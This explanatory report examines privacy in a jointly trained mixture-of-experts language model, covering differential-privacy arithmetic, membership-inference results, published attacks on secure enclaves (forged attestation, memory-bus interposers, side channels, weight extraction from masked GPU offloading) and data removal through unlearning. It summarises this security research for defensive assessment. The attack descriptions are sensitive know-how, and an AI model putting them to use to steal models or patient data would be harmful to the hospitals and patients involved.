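In other words, including a patient's note can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. This allowance is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails. If δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain note was in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 1. Under pure differential privacy, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, they can rise to 2.72 to 1, a probability of 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. If the attacker starts at 1% instead, the probability can rise to 2.7%.

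| ε | Largest likelihood ratio | A 50% suspicion can reach | A 1% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 | 98.2% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

Researchers often use ε = 8 for language models, which is a very weak mathematical guarantee of privacy. But ε sets an upper limit on leakage, and real attackers usually learn far less than that limit allows.

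The guarantee covers only the effect of including a record, so the model can still learn general facts. If the notes show that a drug often causes a rash, the model may correctly predict that a patient who takes the drug has a rash, even if her own note was never used.

Differential privacy also suits a trained expert better than a database. An expert can learn a pattern that many notes share while hiding each note's contribution. When a retrieval system quotes one patient's note, its answer depends almost entirely on that note, which a small ε does not allow.

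### Training with noise

The usual method changes how the training program combines gradients. Dm, Le-Duc and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, write each step as

noisy gradient = (sum of clipped gradients + random noise) / B

where *B* is the expected number of records in a batch. The program first computes a separate gradient for each record and clips it, which means shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit *C*. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). No record can then pull the sum further than 1 in any direction. The program adds random noise in proportion to *C* and divides by *B*.

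If each note's contribution is limited to 1 and averaged over a batch of 1,000, a single note can contribute at most 0.001 to the result. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, added before averaging, is also typically about 0.001 in each entry, so it obscures the note. A pattern that all 1,000 notes share can contribute up to 1, so the model can still learn it. Each further step uses up some of the privacy limit, so a longer training run needs more noise per step to achieve the same ε.

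Every weight receives noise, so the total noise grows with the number of weights. In this example, the noise across a million weights has a combined length of about 1, as large as the strongest possible signal. Across the 4.3 billion weights of a FlexOlmo expert, it would be about 66. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the damage, because the noise changes from step to step and partly cancels out, but the growth in noise is one reason to prefer a small adapter.

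After training, the hospital can release the weights without weakening the guarantee, no matter how many questions people ask the model, as with PATE's student model. But the guarantee covers only what went through the noisy procedure. FlexOlmo's router row starts from a plain average of private documents, so the hospital would also have to add noise to that average and similarly protect the classifier that picks its public stand-ins. Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for sensitive data but did not train an expert with it.

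### One note, one patient or one hospital

A privacy guarantee for one record can be much weaker for a person who contributed many. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares two ways to protect everything a person contributed. The simpler one derives a guarantee for a group of records from the guarantee for a single record. Under pure differential privacy, removing one record changes the likelihood of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. Removing *k* records therefore changes it by a factor of at most e^(*k*ε), so the privacy parameter for the group is *k* × ε.

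The family-practice data had about 14 notes per patient. With ε = 1 for each note, the limit for a typical patient would be 14, which allows a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 million. To give that patient an ε of 1, the hospital would need an ε of about 0.07 per note. Tighter calculations exist for the usual training method, but a small ε tells patients very little unless the hospital also says whether it applies to each note or each patient.

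The second method averages all of a patient's gradients before clipping, so each patient counts as one contributor regardless of how many notes they have. This gives the protection patients would expect, but it leaves fewer contributions to outweigh the noise, with 26,948 patients instead of 378,035 notes.

Neither method protects the hospital itself. A treatment protocol that appears in thousands of notes is a general pattern, so the model can learn and reveal it. The same is true of a company's manufacturing process if hundreds of its documents describe it. Protecting an owner's data as a whole would require training to produce almost the same model whether or not that owner took part. That is possible when many owners train shared weights. But an expert trained on one hospital's notes would have to learn almost nothing from them, so the hospital would have no reason to contribute the expert.

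### How well does it work in practice?

The ε gives an upper limit on the leak, while a successful attack shows that at least some data leaks. Marek and colleagues attacked models they had adapted with and without differential privacy, mainly Pythia 1B, a small language model. They measured how well each attack distinguished training records from others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The stronger attacker had a comparison model trained the same way on similar records, while the weaker one had only the public model. The table shows results averaged over four ways of adapting the model.

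| Private data | Attacker | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the public training data | Strong | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Similar to the public training data | Weaker | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Different from it | Strong | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Different from it | Weaker | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that ε = 8 leaves sensitive data vulnerable and recommend values below 0.1. The weaker attacker hardly beat guessing at ε = 8, so this advice depends on the results for the stronger attacker. That threat is realistic because another hospital in the consortium might well have similar records and train such a comparison model.

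The strong attacker's scores may be inflated, however. At ε = 0.1, the privacy guarantee should limit the expected score to about 0.55, but the averages were 0.61 and 0.64. If the training provided that guarantee, some of the attacker's success must come from something other than the leak. One possible reason is that Marek and colleagues tried several attack settings and reported the best score. The results at ε = 8 may be too high for the same reason.

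Dm and colleagues tested differential privacy on models with experts. Ordinary private training applies one clipping limit to the whole model, so large gradients in the shared layers can shrink the experts' gradients. RAPTOR trains the shared layers and the experts in turn, each with its own clipping limit. It also assigns every record to a single expert, so updating all the experts in a layer uses no more of the privacy budget than updating one.

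The researchers measured the leakage on a task where the model decides whether a passage answers a question. Their attack tried to identify training records by comparing the model with 64 others, and they set it to wrongly flag only 0.1% of the records that weren't in the training data. At that setting, random guessing would find 0.1% of the training records.

| Training | Accuracy | Training records found |
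|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 91.2% | 3.00% |
| ε = 8 | 85.3% | 0.58% |
| ε = 4 | 84.7% | 0.28% |
| ε = 1 | 83.3% | 0.15% |

Most of the loss in accuracy comes from using differential privacy at all. Moving from ε = 8 to ε = 1 lowers accuracy by only two more points and brings the attack close to guessing, so a hospital that has accepted the first loss has little reason to stop at 8. The loss varies by task. At ε = 8, accuracy fell by only half a point for judging whether a film review is positive, but by about five points for judging whether one sentence follows from another. RAPTOR was more accurate than ordinary private training but leaked slightly more. At ε = 8, the attack found 0.58% of RAPTOR's training records, compared with 0.45% for ordinary private training.

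All three tasks involve choosing among two or three answers, so they provide little evidence of how much worse the privacy protection would make a model that writes discharge letters. RAPTOR also assumes that one party holds all the records and can assign each to one expert. In a consortium, two hospitals may have treated the same patient, and both experts would then have learned from that patient. If each hospital guarantees the patient an ε of 1, the combined limit is 2.

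Even noise too weak to give a useful guarantee can reduce leaks. Mitchell and colleagues added so little noise while training a small version of Gemma 3 that the formal guarantee was practically worthless. Each planted email appeared only once, and most kinds of planted text became hard to detect. But some of the emails designed to be memorable still exceeded the researchers' warning level. A hospital that had tested its model with only the older kinds of planted text would have wrongly concluded that the noise was sufficient.

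## How far can secure enclaves be trusted?

Enclaves offer a hospital a compromise between handing its expert's weights to the host and running the expert on its own premises over a slow connection. The expert runs in the host's data centre, but inside hardware designed to keep the host out. This works reasonably well against an intruder who controls the host's software, provided the machine has the latest security fixes, but much less well against a host who can open up the server.

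### Encrypted memory, isolation and attestation

A hospital can easily encrypt its expert on disk or in transit over a network. But a processor normally needs unencrypted data in memory to compute with it, and whoever runs the machine can read that memory. In an enclave, a circuit in the processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The key stays inside the processor, so someone who taps the wires to the memory chips sees only encrypted data.

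Encryption alone doesn't stop other software on the same machine from requesting the data from the processor. Cloud servers usually run several virtual machines, which are simulated computers, under a control program called the hypervisor. An ordinary hypervisor can read everything in its virtual machines. With SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for enclaves, the processor keeps a table listing the owner of each page of memory and blocks any access that conflicts with it.

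The hospital can't see any of this from a distance, so it relies on attestation. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a measurement, a short fingerprint of the software loaded into the enclave. Changing even one character of the software changes the fingerprint. The hardware puts the measurement in a report and signs the report with a key the chip's maker vouches for.

Enclaves differ in how much they protect. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, explain that Intel's SGX protects selected parts of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Existing software can run unchanged in a protected virtual machine, but the hospital then has to trust everything inside it, including the operating system. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips extend the protection to graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of a language model's arithmetic.

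### One question to a hospital's expert

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines Intel's and Nvidia's protections. The hospital would store its expert in encrypted form on the host's servers and use a separate key service, which runs in its own enclave. After checking that enclave's attestation, the hospital would give the service the decryption key and a policy listing the software the hospital accepts.

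The host then starts a protected virtual machine, and the processor measures its software. The virtual machine sends the GPU a random number, which the GPU must include in its signed report so that nobody can reuse an old report. Software in the virtual machine checks that Nvidia has not revoked the GPU's certificates and compares the GPU's measurements with the values Nvidia publishes. The key service receives both reports and checks them against the hospital's policy. Finally, the virtual machine measures the program that will run the model. The key service releases the decryption key only if that measurement also matches the policy.

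A doctor's question now travels over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The doctor's software should also check the attestation, because the question may describe a patient. The processor sends the encrypted data to the GPU, the GPU runs the expert, and the answer returns the same way.

The host can still see who connects, when, how long the messages are and how heavily the processors are used. It may also see whatever the program sends outside the enclave. Forough and colleagues point out that protecting the model doesn't automatically protect the databases and other services it uses, so a retrieval system could run its language model in an enclave and still expose the documents it looks up.

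Attestation identifies the program but doesn't establish that it is harmless. If the approved program saves every question to an ordinary disk, the report will still be valid even though the host will have the questions. The hospital, or someone it trusts, therefore has to read the code and confirm that it produces the approved fingerprint.

Administrators can also have access to protected data. Many data centres manage their programs with Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues warn that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine and read sensitive data there. A hospital that checked only the virtual machine's attestation could miss this problem. The researchers' system gives the key only to the measured program and disables the functions that copy the program's memory.

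### What protection costs

Schambach and colleagues call their system's overhead negligible, but that is in comparison with an ordinary enclave. They also compared an enclave with no protection at all, using a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on one H200 GPU:

| Measure | Smallest load tested | Largest load tested |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time between tokens | 74% (one request at a time) | 35% (64 at a time) |
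| Extra time before the first token | 38% (32-token question) | 11% (1,024-token question) |

If an unprotected model takes 10 milliseconds per token, a 128-token answer takes about 1.3 seconds. A 74% overhead raises that to 2.2 seconds. A doctor would hardly mind, but the host would need more GPUs to serve the same number of doctors. The overhead falls as the GPU gets more work, probably because part of the time needed to encrypt its traffic is fixed.

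Forough and colleagues report that cryptographic methods, which need no trusted hardware, slow computation by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The same 1.3 seconds would then become anything from two minutes to three and a half hours. This explains much of the interest in enclaves. In a 2025 survey that Forough and colleagues cite, 18% of organisations were using enclaves in production and another 57% were testing them.

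### Attacks through the host's software

An enclave's main advantage over an ordinary virtual machine is that it should withstand a host that controls the hypervisor. Two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP show that this protection sometimes fails.

*Mior* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich, attacks the table that records who owns each part of memory. The researchers interfered with the server's start-up, which left part of the table blank even though the start-up checks passed. The hypervisor could then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

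In a second test, the team gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. The malicious machine's signed report then described software it was not running. A key service that relied on such a report would send the hospital's key to a program that copies the expert.

The attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS (the software that starts the machine). A host controls both, and AMD's threat model assumes that the BIOS may be hostile. The researchers tested only one processor, from AMD's Zen 5 generation, but think the two previous generations may also be affected. Their group has found several flaws of this kind. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces these flaws to designers putting performance ahead of security in the fast links that join the parts of a modern processor. The fix for one earlier attack on the same table does not stop Mior.

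In *SKYFALL*, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google found that a hypervisor could read parts of a virtual machine's saved state left behind in the processor's cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. They recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. In the hospital's case, such a key might unlock the stored expert. The researchers had made the recovery easier by changing the machine's software to pause at the right moment, but according to The Hacker News, a real attacker could find that moment by running the virtual machine one step at a time.

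A third flaw concerns the connection to the enclave. The doctor's software must confirm that the machine that passed attestation is also the one at the other end of the encrypted connection. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert the connection to a compromised machine while the software checked a genuine machine's attestation report. The attacker would not have to break into the genuine enclave, because the doctor's question would never reach it. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affected real products, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

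### Attacks that need a visit to the server

Two other attacks place a small circuit board between the processor and a memory chip. Both also require control of the host's software.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues exploited a weakness in how servers encrypt memory. If the processor writes the same value to the same place twice, the encrypted values match. For example, an observer who sees the encrypted values A, B, A in a place that records whether the current patient has HIV learns that the first and third patients have the same status. The team used enough patterns like this to recover secret keys without breaking the encryption itself.

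One of those keys was an Intel attestation key, taken from a fully updated machine. Whoever holds it can sign a valid report for an unprotected machine. One compromised processor can therefore endanger owners whose own data centres are secure, if their key services accept a report from any genuine Intel chip. Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer.

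*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the lack of a guarantee called freshness. The processor can decrypt what it reads from memory, but it can't tell whether the data is the latest version. Suppose an enclave stores the number of questions an insurer may still ask, and changes it from 1 to 0. If the attacker's circuit blocks that change, the processor will later read the 1, decrypt it correctly and allow another question.

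The researchers used this to interfere with the data that controls memory access. On Intel's TDX, they switched another virtual machine into debug mode, copied its unencrypted memory, and restored the original data so the victim had no sign of tampering. They also gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that reading the victim's memory worked only in TDX's default mode. An optional, stronger mode did not prevent the forged measurement.

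Both attacks are inexpensive. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on equipment, and the DDRop board costs less than $200. The attacker needs access to the server only once, for a few minutes, to install the board.

| Attack | Access required | What failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mior* | Hypervisor and BIOS | Isolation and attestation | Firmware updates |
| *SKYFALL* | Hypervisor | Secrecy of data inside the processor | Processor and firmware updates |
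| Attested-connection flaw | A compromised machine and a way to divert the connection | The link between the report and the connection | None of seven methods worked |
| *TEE.fail* | Server hardware and operating system | Secrecy of memory, then attestation | No update for the memory encryption in current chips |
| *DDRop* | Server hardware, hypervisor and BIOS | Freshness, then isolation and attestation | Probably no full repair on current chips |

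### Does the operator count as an attacker?

The chipmakers responded to TEE.fail by saying they do not promise that these products will withstand attacks on the hardware. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company therefore plans no mitigation, and cites an earlier technical paper that listed the exclusion. Intel also considers such attacks out of scope.

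Researchers reply that enclaves are sold as protection from the operator, who owns the building and employs the technicians. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Schneier (2025) calls physical access "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who could get that access, including data-centre staff, contractors, anyone who handles the server in transit, and authorities with the legal power to demand it.

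AMD disclosed the exclusion, so a careful buyer could have known about it, but the marketing suggests broader protection. Kodalapura, writing for Intel, presents TDX as a response to adversaries "ranging from malicious insiders to compromised hypervisors", and malicious insiders surely include a technician who tampers with a server using a circuit board. The exclusion means the hospital must rely partly on the host's promise to guard its server racks and not tamper with them, instead of on a technical guarantee alone.

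The enclave's security therefore depends heavily on who owns the data centre. If the consortium runs the enclave in its own data centre, the party with the strongest interest in copying the expert also has physical access to the hardware. If the consortium instead rents protected machines from a large cloud company, the cloud company has that access. It could still attack the hardware, but it has less to gain from copying one hospital's expert and more to lose if somebody finds out.

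### What can owners check?

Flaws in start-up software and processor logic can often be fixed. AMD lists fixes for Mior and SKYFALL dated August 12, 2026. It also planned to send server makers further updates, in November for SKYFALL and in December for Mior. Server makers must then pass the updates on and the host must install them, so a machine may stay vulnerable for some time after AMD releases them.

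The hospital can check this without relying on the host, because an attestation report includes version numbers for the machine's software. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, a bulletin on another flaw, gives the values that show whether a machine has the fix. A key service can refuse any machine with a lower value. However, installing a fix can't retrieve an expert that somebody has already copied.

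Chipmakers sometimes fix flaws that they consider out of scope. AMD says in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that an attack required physical access and fell outside its threat model, but it released updates anyway. That flaw was in software that could be replaced, whereas memory encryption is built into the chip. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change how current processors encrypt memory. DDRop exploits a gap in the same encryption, so updates may block particular uses of the gap but probably can't close it.

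The server version of SGX has weaker memory protection because it supports more encrypted memory. Chuang and colleagues describe an older version that had stronger protection but supported only 512 megabytes, while the server version supports up to a terabyte. A FlexOlmo expert with 4.3 billion weights takes up about 8.6 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it would not have fit in the older version's encrypted memory.

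Until better chips exist, owners can limit which machines they accept. Chuang and colleagues describe two options. The key service can require evidence that a processor is in a known cloud data centre, or it can keep a list of individual processors it trusts. Either would make an attestation key stolen from a chip elsewhere much less useful. The hospital would still depend on whoever vouches for the processors' locations.

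### What memory accesses reveal

Even when encryption and isolation work, the host may learn something from how a computation runs, through leaks called side channels. Suppose a language model looks up each word of a question in a table, and the row for "HIV" is in a known part of memory. If the host sees the processor read that part, it learns that the question probably mentions HIV, even though it never sees the word or the row's contents.

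Researchers from the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google built a tool called TDXRay that tracks such patterns in Intel's protected virtual machines. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the enclave can prevent the leak by following Intel's guidance. AMD's response, also titled *TDXRay*, describes the techniques as known and outside the SEV-SNP threat model, and refers developers to existing good practice. Both companies thus leave it to developers to prevent the leak.

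The usual precaution is to make the program access memory in the same pattern whatever the data. In the example, it could read every row of the table for each word and keep only the one it needs, which for a table of 50,000 rows means 50,000 reads instead of one. A hospital that reviews the program should therefore look for memory accesses that depend on the text, as well as obvious leaks such as logs.

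Mixture-of-experts models have a further side channel, because the router's choice of experts depends on the text. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* tested this with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. The attacker saw only which experts the model selected for each token, without their weights or outputs. A second network, trained on 100 million tokens of web text with known selections, then guessed the text. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens in new 32-token passages. A simpler network that treated each token separately recovered 63.1%, so context accounts for much of the success.

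A short calculation shows why this is possible. At each layer, gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of its 32 experts. There are 35,960 ways to do so, which gives at most about 15 bits of information per layer (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), or 363 bits over the model's 24 layers. Some selections are more common than others, and the researchers estimate from the actual selections that the total is at most 206 bits. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits.

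FlexOlmo selects 4 of 8 experts, which allows 70 combinations per layer and up to 196 bits of information over 32 layers. The true figure would be much lower, because the choices at different layers are related and FlexOlmo's experts divide the text by subject. The published attack used expert selections from every layer and training examples from the same model, and its strongest results are for short passages. It shows that the risk is serious, but not how much of a long clinical question a host could recover from FlexOlmo.

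If each owner's expert runs on a separate machine, a host can tell from network traffic when the model selects the hospital's expert. If all the experts share a machine, differences in power use or processor activity might reveal the selections, although the researchers did not carry out that part of the attack. Randomly changing some of the recorded selections made the attack less accurate but did not eliminate the leak. The researchers suggest giving every expert similar amounts of work, adding dummy computation or regularly renumbering the experts, but they have not measured the overhead. They also advise hosts to protect any log of the selections as carefully as the text. A consortium that kept such a log to pay contributors might be storing enough information to reconstruct the doctors' questions.

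### Enclaves that borrow an unprotected GPU

Some designs save money by keeping only part of the computation in an enclave. The enclave hides the data, sends it to an ordinary GPU for the heavy arithmetic, and corrects the result. Suppose the data is 5 and the GPU's task is to multiply it by 3. The enclave adds a secret random number, 7, and sends the GPU 12. The GPU returns 36, and the enclave subtracts 3 × 7 = 21 to get the right answer, 15, without the GPU ever receiving the 5.

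To make this correction, the enclave needs the result of applying the GPU's calculation to the random part. Computing that result for every question would require the enclave to do the heavy arithmetic itself, so many designs prepare a few random patterns and their corrections in advance, then mix them in new proportions for each question.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows that this shortcut defeats the protection. Suppose the data is (5, 3, 4) and every mask is a multiple of one pattern, (1, 2, 0). If the enclave adds 7 times the pattern, the GPU receives (12, 17, 4). The last number is unchanged. The first two still reveal something about the data, because twice the first minus the second is 7 both before and after masking. This is true whatever multiple the enclave chooses. A real system has more patterns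 and far longer lists of numbers, but the masks still leave most combinations of the numbers unchanged.

Saini and colleagues used this to attack a design that protects a model's weights by secretly shuffling them. They recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. If an owner's expert ran this way, an attacker could steal its weights, along with any traces of patients' notes in them.

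They also defeated a method for catching a dishonest GPU. The enclave mixes in test questions whose answers it already knows, but it builds them from ten fixed examples. An attacker who learns to recognise the tests can answer them correctly and falsify everything else.

Saini and colleagues assumed that the enclave was perfectly secure, so better hardware security would not have prevented either attack. Using new random masks for every question would have prevented both, but the enclave would then lose most of the speed it gained from the GPU. A GPU with its own protection avoids the problem, and the overheads of 11% to 74% that Schambach and colleagues measured look modest by comparison.

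### The answer still leaves

Even if the chipmakers repaired every flaw described here and the host could see nothing inside the enclave, the answer sent to the doctor could still contain a passage from a patient's notes that the expert had memorised. Encryption would protect that passage from the host on its way to the doctor, but not from the doctor or from an insurer who had borrowed the doctor's login.

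The program inside the enclave can limit questions and answers in the same ways a hospital's own server does in federated retrieval, and attestation gives the hospital good evidence that the host is running the agreed program. But a filter that misses paraphrased diagnoses will miss them inside an enclave too, so the hospital still needs to limit what the expert memorises.

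## Does removing an owner's expert withdraw the data?

A hospital may want its notes out of the consortium's model because its expert leaks them or because the agreement has ended. With FlexOlmo, the host can delete the hospital's expert and keep the rest. This removes all of the notes' influence on the merged model, provided nobody has trained the model since the merge. It doesn't affect copies of the expert, saved answers, or other models trained on those answers. Deleting the expert can also reveal something about the notes.

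### Why separation makes deletion simple

Exact unlearning leaves a model as it would have been if the deleted data had never been used. This is difficult after ordinary training. In FlexOlmo, however, owners train separately, so the hospital's notes change only the hospital's expert and router row. If the host deletes both, the remaining weights are the same as if the hospital had never joined. Shi and colleagues therefore claim that removing an expert "guarantees complete removal" of its data. The claim follows from how the model is built, so it doesn't require testing the model's behaviour.

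Dividing a model into experts doesn't by itself let an owner withdraw data by removing one. Most mixture-of-experts models train all their experts together, so one hospital's notes may affect several of them. *GRIP* (2026), which tries to remove hazardous knowledge from such models, warns that changing a single expert leaves the knowledge stored in others. An attacker can recover it by forcing the router to use those experts.

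When Shi and colleagues removed FlexOlmo's news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its scores for general multiple-choice questions, code and mathematics stayed nearly the same, according to a chart in The Decoder's *FlexOlmo enables organizations to collaboratively train LLMs without data sharing*. With another language model as the judge, the full model had scored 80.7 for news writing and the public model 76.0. If removing the expert returns the model to roughly the public model's level, the loss is about five points. The loss could be larger, because the other owners' experts score only between 42.6 and 57.6 for news on their own.

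The public model wrote news fairly well even though Shi and colleagues had filtered news articles out of its training data. This is good for the host, but a publisher that threatens to leave may have little bargaining power, at least over general writing ability. Facts that appear only in the publisher's archive might be worth more, but the test did not measure them.

### What the deletion may miss

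The guarantee covers the weights as they were when the host merged the experts. The table lists what else the hospital's notes may have influenced.

| What may remain | What would remove it | What protects the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to a router tuned after the merge | Tuning again from the original rows, without the hospital | A promise to do so, after which the removal is exact |
| Changes to other weights from later training | Repeating that training without the hospital's expert | A promise to do so, after which the removal is exact |
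| Copies of the expert | Deleting every copy | A promise, unless the weights have never left an enclave |
| Stored answers | Finding and deleting them | A promise |
| Models trained on the answers | Retraining them without those answers | A promise, often from someone the hospital has never dealt with |

The router is the easiest part to fix. FlexOlmo's optional tuning adjusts all the rows together, so the publisher's row changes in response to the hospital's row and the public documents the hospital chose, and keeps those changes after the hospital leaves. Tuning used 5 billion tokens, a tenth of what each expert trained on, so repeating it is practical for a host that has saved the original rows. The host could also skip the tuning, which would lower the average on the 31 tasks from 52.4 to 51.3.

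Later training is harder to undo. Suppose the host trains the merged model to follow instructions and updates all its weights. The hospital's expert helps produce the predictions, so it affects the gradients for every other expert. Deleting it afterwards doesn't reverse the resulting changes to the other experts' weights.

The influence can also pass through new data. *When Unlearning Fails* (2026) studies networks of AI agents that learn from records of their own work. A model that has learned from the hospital's notes affects which records the agents collect, and those records train the next version. The paper proposes logging which model was in use when, and who contributed to it. After a deletion request, the server replays the log to estimate where the influence has spread. The influence fades if later rounds use only clean data, but this estimate is weaker than the guarantee from dropping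 an untouched expert.

Removing an expert from a shared model doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Shi and colleagues have published FlexOlmo's weights for anyone to download, and according to Ai2, the Danish project that adapted FlexOlmo wants users to download the experts they need and run them on their own hardware. That would suit a contributor who is happy to publish its expert permanently. A hospital that might want to leave should keep its expert on its own server, or in an enclave whose key service it controls. With an enclave, the hospital can leave by refusing to release the key again, which is a technical guarantee as long as the hardware has kept the weights inside.

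### What survives when another model learns from the answers

Developers often use distillation, in which they train a smaller model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). If the teacher included the hospital's expert, the student may pick up some of what the expert learned, even though the student never processed the hospital's notes.

*Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether student models reveal their teacher's training data. The researchers trained the teachers on half of a set of 11,000 examples of instructions and responses, trained the students on the other half, and checked that the halves did not overlap. Attacks on the students could still tell which records had trained the teacher. The best attack scored from 0.64 to 0.83 depending on the distillation method, where 0.5 is guessing. The students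 also reproduced 11.35% of the examples that the teacher had memorised.

*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports a much lower figure for copied text. Of 1,955 examples that the teacher had memorised but a baseline model trained in the ordinary way had not, the student had memorised 18, or 0.9%. Zhang and colleagues did not exclude examples that a baseline also memorised, a step that removes many easy passages. In their tests, copying was most common in classification and in questions about a supplied passage, where a capable model might give the same answer without having memorised it. A student is therefore unlikely to reproduce many of the hospital's notes, but it may still reveal that a particular patient's notes were among them.

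Data that was only given to a model as context can also leave a trace in another model. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied a method in which a student model writes text and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token, while the teacher receives private records as extra context. The paper found that the finished student can reveal which records the teacher received, even when the usual loss-based test shows little. A hospital that supplies notes only as context, as in federated retrieval, would face this risk if the host trained a student this way.

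Student models, which learn from another model's answers, can even undo a deletion from that model. *Tracing Knowledge Lineage for Federated Unlearning under Mutual Distillation* (Ding, Huang and Wang, 2026) considers a server and many small devices whose models learn from one another's answers. After the server removes some data from its model, the devices keep sending answers that the data influenced, and the server's model picks up that influence again. Ding and colleagues call this resurrection. The server's stored answers can have the same effect if it reuses them for training.

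Leftover influence dies out if each unit of it produces less than one unit in the next round. If that ratio is 0.8, one initial unit adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.8), or 5 units, over all rounds. If it is 1.1, the influence grows without limit. Ding and colleagues prove that correcting only some of the models is enough when the ratio is below 1, and that averaging weights alone never raises it to 1. Distillation can raise it to 1, because one teacher model passes influence to many students without losing any.

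Their method uses the server's records to choose the set of models that takes the fewest resources to correct. On a benchmark of invented facts, it left the deleted material with 18% to 52% less influence than the best alternative did, using 6% to 12% of the resources. The server also blocks answers that contain the deleted material, but some influence may still get through, because models that share the same base can pass on traits that don't appear in their answers. And the server can correct only the models in its records, which won't include a student model that a company has quietly trained on the consortium's answers.

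### Deleting one patient instead of one hospital

Dropping an expert removes everything the hospital contributed. If a single patient asks the hospital to delete her notes, it will want to remove only those notes from its expert. The surest way is to retrain the expert without them.

Retraining an expert takes a lot of computation for one request. Training FlexOlmo's public model on a trillion tokens took 512 graphics processors three days, or almost 37,000 processor-hours. At the same rate per token, retraining an expert on 50 billion tokens would take more than 1,800 processor-hours.

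SISA, a method from 2021, reduces the retraining needed to delete a record by dividing the data into shards. The developer trains a separate model on each shard, and the system combines their predictions. Only the model for the deleted record's shard has to be retrained. The developer also trains each model on its shard in slices and saves the weights after each slice, so retraining can start just before the slice that contained the record. FlexOlmo resembles SISA with one shard per owner.

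With ten shards, deleting one note takes about a tenth of the work of full retraining. But requests often cover several records. The patients in the family-practice study had about 14 notes each. If a hospital scatters 14 notes at random among ten shards, each shard has a 0.9¹⁴, or 23%, chance of receiving none, so on average 7.7 shards need retraining. S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, report that a typical request affects eight or nine shards out of ten. The hospital could avoid this by keeping each patient's notes in one shard.

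S K and colleagues instead try to predict which records people will delete together and place them in the same shards. This reduced the number of affected shards to between two and five, but the time per deletion stayed within about 7% of SISA's. SISA's other weakness is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data, so when a shard's model retrains, they have it also learn from the predictions of the unaffected models. This improves accuracy, but as with student models, a record's influence can spread beyond the model trained on it. If a record is later deleted from a shard whose model supplied predictions, every model that learned from those predictions must retrain, and so must the models that learned from those models.

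### Models that can subtract a record

Some models need no retraining because they depend on the data only through sums. Suppose a model predicts *y* as *w* × *x*, and chooses

w = (sum of x × y) / (sum of x²)

For the records (1, 3), (2, 4) and (3, 9), the sums are 38 and 14, so *w* is 38 / 14, or about 2.71. To delete the third record, the developer subtracts 27 from the first sum and 9 from the second. The new value is 11 / 5, or 2.2, exactly what training on only the first two records would give.

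Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, apply this idea to image classifiers. Fixed filters turn each image into a list of numbers, and stored sums determine the weights that turn the list into a label. Deletion is harder because the system also chooses a setting and labels some images itself, and removing data might reverse those choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculate how far the deletion can move each score and recheck only the choices close enough to change. In 2,400 deletion requests, the result always matched full retraining, apart from tiny rounding errors. For a single set of weights, deletion was 52 to 70 times faster than retraining, compared with 4 to 14 times for SISA.

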